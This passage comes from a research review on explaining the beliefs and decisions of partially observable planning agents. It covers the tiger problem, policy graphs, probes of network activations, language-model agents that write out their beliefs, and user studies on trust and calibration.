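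An engineer can tell apart the two agents from the start of this section by testing them on beliefs outside the record. For example, the engineer can give each agent a belief of 0.94 and see whether it opens a door. Seven such tests, each halving the remaining interval between 0.85 and 0.970, locate the threshold to within 0.001 if the search is accurate enough. With many hidden features, an engineer can test only a tiny fraction of the possible beliefs, so it makes sense to start with those the agent could reach after a likely change, such as a worn sensor or a different starting belief.

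None of these tests would detect the missing sound from the right, because the remaining statements are true. Detecting the omission requires comparing the explanation with the complete record. Lu and colleagues checked whether each of their 21 explanations mentioned the required evidence, and 15 passed every check. But a check that only looks for a risk figure can't establish whether 34.1% or 78.4% is correct. A program could instead compare every number in the explanation with the saved tree and list the actions and observations that the explanation omits.

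## Can an agent without an explicit belief be explained this way?

Comparing an explanation with a saved search tree, or planning again from an altered belief, only works if the agent has a search tree and an explicit belief. Agents that act on a learned vector or on the text of their history usually have neither. A program can still produce something that reads like a belief history for such an agent, but it is harder to show that the agent acts on it.

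### A memory small enough to draw

Nishimori, Koyamada and Ishii (2023), in *End-to-End Policy Gradient Method for POMDPs and Explainable Agents*, give the agent a memory so small that people can inspect all of it. The memory takes one of a fixed number of values. At each step, the agent chooses a new value $y_t$ from the previous observation and the previous value, and then an action from the current observation and $y_t$:

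$$\pi(a_t, y_t \mid o_t, o_{t-1}, y_{t-1}) = \pi(a_t \mid o_t, y_t)\;\xi(y_t \mid o_{t-1}, y_{t-1})$$

Nobody decides in advance what the memory values mean. Training treats choosing a memory value like choosing an action, and it makes choices that led to a high reward more likely. On the two test problems, the same learning method without a memory did no better than chance.

The researchers ran the trained agent 10,000 times and counted how often each combination of observation and memory value followed each of the others. The combinations that occurred became the nodes of a transition graph, each labelled with the agent's action.

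In the Heaven/Hell problem, the agent walks to a fork where one branch leads to a reward and the other to an equal penalty, but only the starting cell shows which branch has the reward. The graph showed that the agent used its two memory values to store the location of the reward until it reached the fork. It also showed that the agent wasted a step before setting off when the reward was on the right.

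The agent for the tiger problem had ten memory values. According to the graph, it opens a door after hearing the tiger behind the other one at least twice in a row. This differs from waiting for a lead of two, meaning two more sounds from one side than from the other. If two in a row is always enough, the agent opens the right-hand door after hearing right, left, left, but keeps listening after a single left. The exact belief that the tiger is on the left is 0.85 in both cases, so no rule based on the belief alone could produce both actions. Such an agent would meet the tiger in 4.8% of episodes, compared with 3.0% for one that waits for a lead of two.

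Nishimori and colleagues argue that the memory values let people interpret the agent's belief about the hidden state. But the values are only labels, like the nodes of a finite-state controller. A program could attach a probability to each node by simulating the agent and counting how often the tiger is on the left when the agent is at that node. If the agent remembers only the last sound, the node it reaches when it hears a sound from the left that doesn't repeat the previous sound gets a probability of 0.78. The exact belief there is either 0.85 or 0.5, depending on earlier sounds that the agent has forgotten. So 0.78 is the belief that the agent's memory justifies, and an explanation that reported 0.85 would attribute to the agent information it no longer has.

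The method depends on the memory taking only a few values. Nishimori and colleagues acknowledge that a continuous or high-dimensional memory would be much harder to learn and explain.

### Watching the agent from outside

Sometimes an investigator can't change the agent or look inside it. *Intention-aware policy graphs* (Gimenez-Abalos, Alvarez-Napagao and colleagues, 2024) explains such agents from observations of what they do. The user chooses a list of true-or-false statements that describe a situation, such as "the agent is holding an onion". A program then counts how often the agent takes each action in each situation and how often each outcome follows. These counts form a policy graph.

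The user also proposes desires. A desire is an action in a particular kind of situation, such as handing over soup at the counter. From the counts, the program calculates $I_d(s)$, the probability that the agent will fulfil desire $d$ if it is now in situation $s$. If this probability is above a threshold chosen by the user, the program says that the agent intends to fulfil the desire. A higher threshold makes these statements more reliable but leaves more of the behaviour unexplained. The graph can then answer three questions:

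- What does the agent intend to do? The program lists the desires above the threshold.
- Why did it take this action? The program checks whether the action raises $I_d$, either on average or in some of its possible outcomes.
- How will it fulfil the desire? The program follows the most favourable next situation at every step, or samples possible futures, including failures.

Gimenez-Abalos, Alvarez-Napagao and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Graphs and Intention*, test this on Overcooked, a game in which two agents cook and serve soup. They built each graph from 1,500 episodes. In one example, an agent is holding a dish in front of a pot of finished soup. The program's output is that the agent intends to serve the soup, with a probability of 0.505, and that using the pot raises this probability by 0.08. For "how", the program gives the best case, which is to take the soup, go right, go down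 and hand it over. Almost half the time, the agent instead gives up and leaves the serving to its partner, so this answer has the same weakness as an explanation that follows a single predicted path.

People also explain behaviour by the causal history of someone's reasons, meaning what led to those reasons. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues leave this to future work, reasoning that a user who proposed a desire should already see why it makes sense. This may be true of desires, but it doesn't cover beliefs. A user can understand why an agent wants to avoid a tiger without knowing why it is 97% sure where the tiger is.

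The tiger problem shows what goes wrong without the agent's beliefs. Suppose the observer knows where the tiger is and includes this in the description of the situation. If the tiger is on the left, an agent with the best policy eventually opens the right-hand door in 99.5% of episodes. Even before the agent has heard a sound, when its belief is 0.5, the program would therefore report that it intends to open the right-hand door. If the observer records only the latest sound instead, the agent opens the right-hand door after 24% of the sounds from the left, so a deterministic policy looks random. Recording the lead would solve the problem, but the observer would already have to know that it matters.

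A policy graph also can't explain why the agent rejected an action that it never took while the observer was watching. A planner's search tree can, because the planner simulates actions that it doesn't take.

### Reading a belief from the activations

A researcher with access to the agent's neural network can look for the belief in its activations, the numbers the network computes at each step. The researcher runs the agent in a simulator that provides the true state or the exact belief, records the activations, and fits a simple model, called a probe, that predicts the state or belief from the activations.

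Lambrechts (2022), in *Recurrent networks, hidden states and beliefs in partially observable environments*, applied this idea to recurrent networks that were learning action values. Although the networks weren't trained to represent a belief, their memory shared more information with the belief about task-relevant features as they learned, and less with the belief about irrelevant ones. Networks whose memory contained more information about the belief also earned more reward.

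*State Trace Rationale As Auxiliary Task in Reinforcement Learning* builds the probe into the agent from the start. An extra output of the network predicts a short text with the agent's position, goal, current subgoal, latest progress and inventory, which the researchers describe as a readable account of what the agent believes. The simulator provides the correct text during training. The part of the network that chooses actions works from the same memory as this output but never reads the text, so the text could describe something in that memory that has no effect on the action.

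*Belief-State RWKV for Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* (2026) closes this gap by replacing the opaque memory with an estimate and a measure of its uncertainty. The policy uses both to choose actions, but the uncertainty measure still has to be tested against how often the estimate is wrong.

Researchers have also changed the decoded belief in transformers, the networks behind language models, to see how the predictions change. *Beliefs in feedback* (2026) studies transformers that predict sequences produced by interacting agents. It takes the representation of one agent's belief from a different sequence, inserts it into the network, and compares the new predictions with those that Bayes' rule gives for the inserted belief. Tests that mixed the old and new beliefs in different proportions indicated that the network had learned how predictions depend on beliefs and hadn't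 just memorized cases.

Such an experiment can be misleading, because a belief also determines what the agent expects to observe next. In the tiger problem, the probability that the next sound comes from the left is $0.15 + 0.7b$, so changing the belief always changes the prediction. If an intervention has an effect, the researcher can't tell whether the network was using the belief or only a stored prediction. Larger problems allow a cleaner test. For the robot in the row of four cells, moving probability from the second cell to the fourth changes its belief but not what it expects to see if it stands still. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) reports that changes of this kind have a distinctive effect on the model's representations.

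*Markovian Circuit Tracing* (2026) sets a similar standard for networks summarized as a small set of states. The states must predict transitions in new data, and changing the state inside the network must have the effect the summary implies. One could apply the same test to Nishimori and colleagues' transition graph.

### Beliefs in words

For an agent built on a language model, a more direct solution is to have it write down a belief and then act on what it wrote. *Agent-BRACE* (Singh, Khan and colleagues, 2026) divides the agent into two language models. The belief model reads the goal, the previous belief and the new observation, and writes a list of claims about the world. Each claim has one of seven labels: confirmed, almost certain, probable, possible, unlikely, doubtful or unknown. The policy model receives the goal, this list and the latest observation, but not the earlier history,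 and chooses an action.

The policy model and the belief model were trained together. The policy model receives a reward for completing the task. The belief model receives rewards for claims that are correct and consistent with earlier ones, for success, for using the right format and for using a variety of labels. The last reward is a problem for explanation, because the belief model may label a claim "possible" partly because it was rewarded for variety.

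Singh and colleagues trained the agents on one kind of text adventure and tested them on three kinds. The average success rates for two small language models were:

| Version | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 72.8% | 79.3% |
| Only "confirmed" and "unknown" as labels | 68.3% | 65.3% |
| Only the policy model trained by reinforcement learning | 51.3% | 56.7% |
| Plain summary instead of labelled claims | 39.4% | 45.3% |
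| No written belief, trained by reinforcement learning | 58.3% | 74.0% |

The labels help on average, but not in every case. On cooking tasks, the larger model succeeded 69.0% of the time with the full method and 75.5% of the time without a written belief.

The beliefs themselves are less impressive. Singh and colleagues converted the labels into probabilities and calculated the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the probability and the truth, so lower is better. It fell from 0.40 at the start of an episode to 0.28 by step 14. That is still worse than the 0.25 that random guessing would give, although they describe it as well below that figure. The conversion may be partly responsible, because it treats "unknown" as a probability of zero. A true claim labelled "unknown" therefore gets the worst possible score, even though the agent only said that it didn't know.

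### A Bayesian filter outside the model

The *Belief-State Engine* leaves all estimation to a separate program, which updates the belief by Bayes' rule and gives the language model a table of states and probabilities. Someone has to supply the transition and observation model that the program uses. The language model gets a fresh prompt at every step and never sees the history, so two histories that lead to the same belief produce the same prompt. The paper proves that the combination behaves like any other policy based on the belief, which doesn't guarantee that it chooses good actions.

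The abstract describes a comparison with six other agents, ten ablations (tests that remove or change one component) and a replication on an open model, but most of this was only planned. To save money, the researchers ran two of the agents and three of the ablations, all on GPT-4o, with 40 or 25 episodes per setting. They haven't yet compared the engine with POMCP or tested what happens when the language model also sees the history.

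In the tiger problem, where each episode started with one free sound, the results were:

| What the language model sees | Successful episodes | Mean discounted return | Extra sounds per episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latest observation only | 32 of 40 | −12.00 | 0 |
| Its own belief summary in words | 32 of 40 | −12.00 | 0 |
| Probabilities from the engine | 38 of 40 | 3.06 | 1.45 |

The prompt design instructs the language model to maximise the expected immediate reward. An agent that followed this rule exactly would open a door at a lead of two, after 1.7 extra sounds on average, and succeed 97% of the time. GPT-4o came close to this. But when the researchers repeated the engine's setting, only 21 of 25 episodes succeeded, and the mean return was −9.23. They also write that only the confidence interval for the engine's return excludes zero, but that interval runs from −4.41 to 8.24, which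 includes zero.

The agents didn't clearly differ in performance on a second task, an attack on a network of six computers that may or may not be vulnerable. The agent that expressed its belief in words had the highest average return, 7.87 against −2.80 for the engine, but the confidence intervals overlap heavily.

The engine is nearly ideal for explaining a belief. It logs every belief before and after the update, together with the action and observation, so the log-odds weights and the other belief-explanation methods all apply. The action is harder to explain because the language model chooses it without saving any action values or predicted paths. A program could calculate $Q(b,a)$ from the supplied model, which would show whether the choice was good but not how the language model made it.

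### Agents that ignore what they see

*Seeing Isn't Believing* shows why it can be risky to leave the belief update to a language model. In household simulations, an agent may see a knife on a table and then go looking for a knife. To find out what the agent believes, the researchers add a yes-or-no question to its history and compare the model's scores $\ell$ for the two answers:

$$\beta = \left[\ell_{\text{yes}}(h,q) - \ell_{\text{no}}(h,q)\right] - \left[\ell_{\text{yes}}(\varnothing,q) - \ell_{\text{no}}(\varnothing,q)\right]$$

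Here $h$ is the history, $q$ is the question, and $\varnothing$ is an empty history. Each bracket is the log-odds of "yes" against "no", so $\beta$ measures how far the history shifts the log-odds, like the total weight of the sounds in the tiger problem. The researchers subtract the second bracket to remove any bias from the wording of the question, but this also removes any real prior belief, which should count.

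They applied the probe to 100 cases in which an agent had ignored an observation. Before the preceding action, the agents leaned neither way. After the action but before its result, they strongly believed something false, because they expected the action to have a different outcome. The observation then moved them only slightly towards the truth. The researchers call this belief inertia. An exact filter with a reliable sensor would have changed its mind at once. (Since all 100 cases were chosen because the agent had ignored something, they don't show how common inertia is.)

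In the proposed remedy, the agent writes down what it expected, compares this with what it observed, and then writes a new belief. This raised success rates by an average of 10.4 percentage points for trained agents and 3.3 for agents that only received instructions. The written steps would make a useful belief history, because they show when an observation differed from what the agent expected. However, the formula for the first step gives the model the new observation along with its old belief and last action, so the "expectation" may not be a real prediction.

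### Does the reported belief cause the action?

With explicit planners, an engineer can change the belief and plan again. The nearest equivalent for the Belief-State Engine is an ablation that stopped the filter from using observations, which kept the belief in the tiger problem at 0.5. The agent then listened until time ran out in 23 of 25 episodes, compared with an average of 1.28 listens with the normal filter. Only the belief changed in the prompt, so it must have caused the difference.

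Even when an agent states its belief explicitly, the recorded belief may not explain its decisions. The agent that described its belief in words opened a door immediately in all 40 episodes, but its accuracy scores are exactly those of a belief fixed at 50%, where opening a door is worth −45. The agent may have ignored its belief, or it may not have stated a usable one, since the scoring program also records 50% when it can't find usable probabilities in the text. In either case, the recorded belief doesn't explain why the agent opened the door.

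The belief inertia study also includes an intervention, in which the researchers added a description of the true state to the history. The agents' probed beliefs became correct, and the agents completed more tasks. The researchers conclude that the false beliefs had caused the failures. But the added text gave the agents more than the one fact they had missed, and it could have improved their actions independently of the probed beliefs. Adding only the missing fact, and in other runs a false one, would be a better test.

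Other experiments change the belief inside the model. *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026) strengthened the representation of the belief that a model had not chosen and measured how far its preference between two answers shifted. In Llama and Gemma models, the preference shifted as intended significantly more often than the 50% expected by chance. This is evidence that beliefs influence decisions, but not that they fully determine them. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) edited either the written reasoning or the activations of agents in a grid world. It treats words such as "belief" and "preference" as descriptions of what it measures, which is a sensible precaution for all research of this kind.

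Singh and colleagues do not report testing whether a particular label led Agent-BRACE to take a particular action. Their ablations show that agents with seven labels complete more tasks than agents with two, but this does not show how a label affected a single decision. Changing "probable" to "doubtful" in one claim and running the policy model again would test this with little compute.

An agent that sees both its history and its stated belief needs a second check, because it could choose an action from the history and write a belief to match. In the tiger problem, the engineer could keep the stated belief at 0.970 and replace the history "left, left" with "left, right, left, left". An agent that acts on its belief should choose the same action both times. Passing this check doesn't by itself show that an agent acts on a belief. On the network task, the Belief-State Engine's researchers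 compared actions for 24 pairs of histories with equal beliefs. The median difference was zero both for their agent and for the agent that saw only the latest observation and had no belief.

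## Do these explanations help people?

Changing an agent's belief or history tests whether an explanation is true of the agent. Whether the explanation helps the person who reads it is a separate question, and researchers have measured at least four different things to answer it:

- Satisfaction: do people like the explanation or find it useful?
- Trust: how much do they rely on the agent, or say that they would?
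- Calibrated trust: do they rely on the agent when it is right and not when it is wrong?
- Prediction: can they tell what the agent will do next?

An explanation can succeed on some measures of helpfulness and fail on others. For example, an agent in the tiger problem that overestimates the accuracy of its hearing may report that it is 99.5% sure where the tiger is. A user may find this report clear, trust the agent more because of it, and correctly predict when the agent will open a door. But the agent's confidence is too high, so the user trusts it too much.

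### Turning a POMDP into sentences

*The Impact of POMDP-Generated Explanations on Trust and Performance in Human-Robot Teams* (Wang, Pynadath and Hill, 2016) reports some of the earliest experiments with explanations generated from a POMDP. The experiments simulated a robot that scans buildings for gunmen and dangerous chemicals, then tells a human teammate whether each building is safe. The teammate decides whether to put on protective gear before going in. Putting on the gear takes time, but a teammate who enters a dangerous building without it dies, and the team then has to search the whole town again.

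The program has a sentence template for each part of the model and fills it in with the robot's current numbers:

| Part of the model | What the program uses | What the robot tells its teammate |
|---|---|---|
| Action | The choice with the highest expected reward | The doctor's office is safe |
| Belief | The probability that the building is safe | It is 67% confident |
| Observation | The latest sensor readings | It has detected traces of chemicals |
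| Observation model | How often a sensor misses a threat | Its camera misses gunmen 30% of the time |
| Likely outcome | $\sum_s b(s)\,P(\text{injury}\mid s,\text{no gear})$ | There is a 33% chance of injury without gear |
| Reward | The expected reward for each goal separately | Gear is safer but a little slower |

The experiment didn't test all of these. Every robot announced its decision, and some also gave their confidence or their sensor readings. No version gave the chance of injury or the reliability of a sensor. None of the robots' statements described how a robot's belief developed or what it predicted would happen several steps later, so the experiment tested neither a belief history nor a policy tree.

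Wang and colleagues recruited 220 people online and analysed the results of 202. Each person carried out three missions of eight buildings with one version of the robot. The high-ability robot was always right. The low-ability robot had a faulty camera that failed to detect gunmen, so it sometimes wrongly called a building safe. These are the averages for people who worked with the low-ability robot:

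| Measure | No explanation | Two sensors | Three sensors | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the robot's ability (1–7) | 4.31 | 4.28 | 6.07 | 6.15 |
| Self-rated understanding (1–7) | 3.66 | 4.46 | 5.71 | 5.51 |
| Successful missions | 52.2% | 43.0% | 93.7% | 97.0% |
| Correct decisions about gear | 71.9% | 74.0% | 87.0% | 91.9% |
| Recommendations followed | 74.2% | 77.0% | 81.5% | 84.6% |

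Explanations made no significant difference for the high-ability robot. Wang and colleagues suggest that people who never saw the robot make a mistake had no reason to read its explanations carefully.

Reporting what the chemical detector and the camera found didn't help people decide. If the camera reported no gunmen, a teammate who knew it was unreliable still couldn't tell whether there were any. Adding the third sensor, a microphone that could pick up a suspicious conversation, gave the teammate a way to catch the camera's mistakes. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) uses decision theory to describe this kind of benefit, in which an explanation can help a person who has poor information if it tells them more about the true state. The microphone report did this, but it would have been just as useful to someone who had no interest in how the robot reached its decision.

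### Did people trust the robot at the right times?

People who received either of the two helpful explanations trusted the faulty robot about as much as others trusted the perfect one. *Trust Calibration within a Human-Robot Team*, a companion paper by Wang, Pynadath and Hill that largely covers the same data, reports trust ratings between 6.18 and 6.57 for the perfect robot. The similar trust in the two robots looks like a failure of calibration. Wang and colleagues argue that the extra trust in the faulty robot may have been warranted, because the robot was more useful when it gave people a way to spot its errors.

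Their behavioural data support this better than the ratings do. The companion paper puts the robot's error rate at 16.7%. The teammate has only two options, so anyone who ignores a wrong recommendation makes the correct decision. From the last two rows of the table, one can therefore estimate how often people followed right and wrong advice. Without an explanation, they followed about 78% of the right recommendations and 57% of the wrong ones. With the confidence figure, they followed about 96% and 28%. The overall rate at which people followed advice hides this change, and explanations had no significant effect on it. (The estimate is rough, because people who restarted a mission saw some buildings more than once.)

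The improvement may be smaller than it appears. The two helpful explanations came from a second round, which Wang and colleagues added after the two-sensor explanation had failed in the first. Successful missions also rose between the rounds for the perfect robot, from 77% to over 90%, though not significantly, so differences between the rounds may account for some of the improvement. The researchers also excluded some people for incomplete data, all of whom had received explanations. They assigned 25 people to each second-round condition, but only 19 and 18 remained in the two groups that received helpful explanations from the faulty robot.

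The confidence figure was also unusually informative in this experiment. When the camera missed a gunman, another sensor sometimes disagreed, which lowered the robot's confidence when it was likely to be wrong. If the robot had only the camera and overestimated the camera's accuracy, it would report high confidence in its mistakes, like the tiger agent with poor hearing.

The understanding scores are weak evidence that people understood the robot, because they are based on how much people agreed with statements such as "I understand the robot's decision-making process". Wang and colleagues call it concerning that the confidence figure raised the score from 3.66 to 5.51 without revealing anything about that process. A teammate who knows only that the robot is 60% sure can't work out that the camera is broken. People also reported understanding the perfect robot better than the faulty one,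 and the scores correlated strongly with trust (0.71), so they may partly measure how happy people were with the robot.

The first study in *My Actions Speak Louder Than Your Words* (2023) is the same experiment, so the benefits it reports aren't an independent replication. A separate online study, *Investigating the Effects of Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment on Trust and Performance* (Conlon, Szafir and Ahmed, 2022), comes closer to testing calibration directly. Before crossing a grid, a robot reported how well it expected to do. The operator could then let it drive itself or take over, so the researchers could measure trust by who was in control. The reports brought trust closer to the robot's actual ability and improved performance, while operators' self-reported trust rose only slightly. The reports summarised predicted outcomes but didn't explain why the robot chose one action over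 another.

The review *Theory of Mind for Explainable Human-Robot Interaction* (2025) cites one experiment in which a robot's explanations may not have improved understanding or decisions, and another in which explanations at several levels of detail improved comprehension.

### When a full explanation is worse than none

*Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (2026) reports a study that compared contrastive explanations, full explanations and no explanation. BDI agents' beliefs are not probabilities, so the results are relevant to how much an explanation should contain, but not to how it should present uncertainty.

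In one of Winikoff's examples, an agent fetches its own staff card to get coffee from the kitchen. A full explanation of this action has six parts, including that Ann, whose office also has coffee, is not there. If the user asks why the agent didn't borrow a colleague's card, only two parts remain: the agent had its own card and preferred to use it.

Participants read about a pancake-making robot and a search-and-rescue drone, with three situations for each. Winikoff received 161 responses and analysed 104, after excluding 30 people for failing attention checks and 27 for giving inconsistent answers about trust. The second exclusion is risky in a study of trust, because the explanations could have affected how consistently people answered.

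Contrastive explanations led to significantly more trust than full ones, but neither kind differed significantly from no explanation. On a five-point scale, median trust in the two systems was 3.5 and 3.67 with contrastive explanations, and 3.33 and 3.5 with none. With full explanations, it was 3.0 for one system and 3.17 for the other, but the paper is inconsistent about which system had which score. In two of the six situations, people who read full explanations were significantly less confident that the system had done the right thing than people who read no explanation.

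Participants' preferences didn't follow the same pattern. When they saw both versions side by side, they preferred the contrastive one in two situations and the full one in two others, with no significant preference in the rest. In one of the situations where they preferred the full version, the foil was badly chosen. The contrastive explanation covered why the robot flipped the pancake with a spatula instead of tossing it, so it left out that the pancake was ready. Winikoff suggests that few participants had expected the robot to toss it.

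Participants' ratings of their own understanding differed significantly in only one of the six situations (p = 0.04). Even if the explanations made no difference, there would be about a one in four chance of at least one such result in six tests. The study also couldn't measure calibrated trust, because both systems were trustworthy. More trust was the right response here, but a persuasive explanation of a bad decision might raise trust just as much.

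Users may also want different amounts of detail at different moments. In *Effective Explanations for Belief-Desire-Intention Robots*, Wang, Calandra and Klös (2025) asked 33 people about a kitchen robot that did something unexpected, such as opening the dishwasher before it had collected any cups. For each extra point of surprise on a five-point scale, the odds that a participant wanted an explanation were 3.3 times higher. Participants rated explanations that gave the key circumstances behind the action at 4.38 out of 5 for usefulness, compared with 3.88 for a longer list of the robot's beliefs and 1.59 for its overall goal alone. The researchers then built a program that explains an action only if the user wouldn't expect it after the previous action. This addresses the problem Kraske and colleagues raised of predicting when a user will be confused. However, the usefulness ratings measure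 satisfaction, since participants didn't have to use the explanations for anything.

A planning agent might therefore do better to report the two or three observations that changed its belief than to print the whole history. But a short list could leave out contrary evidence, such as the sound from the right in the tiger problem.

### Explanations worded by language models

Fixed templates cover only the questions their designers anticipated. Newer systems use a language model that writes its own answers and looks up the numbers in a planner or simulator. *Large Language Model Explainability for Planning Lunar Rover Trajectories under Uncertainty* (Ho, Adang and colleagues, 2026) presents such an assistant, built for scientists who plan a rover's route between drilling sites on the Moon. The rover's position is known but its speed is uncertain, so the problem is an ordinary Markov decision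 process, not a POMDP.

The assistant can produce contrastive explanations by rerunning the planner under conditions the user chooses, such as a different order of sites. In one test, the reordered route took 24.45 hours, over the 24-hour limit, while the planner's original route takes 20.15 hours. The assistant can also estimate the risk of delay by simulating a route many times. In 200 simulations of the original route, the rover finished on time in 99.5%.

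Ho and colleagues tested the assistant on 115 questions. With the full set of tools and documents, it scored 90.9% for faithfulness, compared with 26.7% for the same language model without them. Faithfulness here means that the simulation data and tool outputs support the factual claims in an answer, which is a weaker requirement than reporting what produced the decision. The assistant is instructed not to mention rewards or value estimates, which the planner uses to choose. The assistant did worst on open questions about how and why. When asked how the planner weighs ice concentration against uncertainty, it gave the correct formula for some wordings and a false account for others.

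Another language model, Claude Opus 4.8, gave the faithfulness scores. Ho and colleagues compared its judgements with their own labels on a sample of 50 responses and found 87.8% agreement. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance, was 0.62, just above the 0.6 they required. The standard error of kappa is about 0.14 because the sample is small, so the judge may not meet the requirement. They also tried GPT-5.4 as a judge, but its judgements matched their labels only half the time. No scientists used the assistant in the evaluation.

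*Integrating Counterfactual Simulations with Language Models for Explaining Multi-Agent Behaviour* (Gyevnár, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) presents AXIS, a system that explains the behaviour of simulated cars by having a language model run experiments before it answers. The model can add a vehicle, remove one, make one act differently, or look up what one was doing. If asked why a car changed lanes, the model might remove the vehicle ahead and check whether the car still changes lanes, then make the car stay in its lane and check whether it has to slow down. After up to ten rounds, it combines the results into an explanation.

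AXIS worked best when every vehicle was visible and drove normally. In one of the harder cases, a car sees another vehicle stop despite having priority, infers that a third vehicle must be hidden behind a building, and stops too. To explain why the car stopped, AXIS has to explain its belief that there is a hidden vehicle. In cases with hidden vehicles, the language models either failed to identify the hidden vehicle as a cause or assumed that all the other vehicles were hidden. None of the four commands directly changes a car's belief, although removing the visible vehicle that stopped might have shown what the inference depended on.

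Gyevnár and colleagues list satisfaction, perceived correctness and prediction among their measures, but all the scores come from Claude 3.5. Explanations from their system, AXIS, scored between 0.23 and 0.64 points higher for correctness on a five-point scale than explanations by the same language models without a simulator. The comparison favours AXIS because it wrote an explanation after every round, and the researchers used the one with the best combination of preference and correctness scores from Claude.

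Gyevnár and colleagues asked the judge to predict a car's goal and next action from each explanation. AXIS made the goal predictions more accurate for four of the five language models, but it improved the next-action predictions for only two and worsened them for the other three. The figures are consistent with a test of 22 questions per model, in which case a typical gain of 0.14 is about three questions. The judge also marked explanations down for leaving out exact distances and times, which people may not want. The researchers recommend checking such scores in a study with human participants.

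### Testing both kinds of explanation on people

People seem able to use probabilities. The confidence figure helped them make better decisions about the faulty robot. Wang and colleagues also cite a medical study in which people did better with percentages than with frequencies such as "2 out of 3", although they said they preferred words to numbers. But no published study appears to have shown people a POMDP agent's belief history and its predicted action paths together, or compared the two.

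Two recent studies offer parts of a suitable design. *The Mirror Agent Model* (2026) asks which of its planned actions an agent should announce so that an observer can infer the whole plan. It models what the observer thinks and chooses the announcement $o$ that maximises

$$\log P^H(\pi, b \mid o)$$

where $P^H$ is the probability that the observer assigns to the agent's true plan $\pi$ and belief $b$ after hearing $o$. In a user study, the most informative announcements were on average the actions that directly achieve the goal, followed by those that best distinguish the true plan and belief from the alternatives. In the tiger problem, "I will open the right-hand door" would tell an observer more than "I will listen", because almost every sensible plan starts with listening. The method assumes that the agent has one definite plan and no uncertainty in its belief, so it would need extending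 to cover a plan that branches.

The other study, *Effective Explanations Support Planning Under Uncertainty* (2026), examines how people guide other people. Fifty participants who could see a whole map wrote messages to direct a partner to hidden treasure. Other participants either rated how helpful the messages were or used them to navigate while seeing only their immediate surroundings. Researchers can therefore check whether the messages rated as more helpful also help people navigate better.

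The tiger problem could supply a similar test for planning agents. One group would see the agent's belief history, a second its predicted action paths, a third both and a fourth neither. If the tiger can switch doors, participants could predict how sure the agent will be after hearing left, left, right and after hearing right, left, left. The belief history should help, because the answers are 52% and 89% even though both sequences contain two lefts and one right. Participants could also predict what an agent that is 97% sure will do with three decisions remaining and with one. The predicted paths should help with this, because the agent listens in the first case and opens the door in the second. To measure calibrated trust, the researchers could give some agents a wrong value for the accuracy of their hearing and let participants overrule the agents' decisions.
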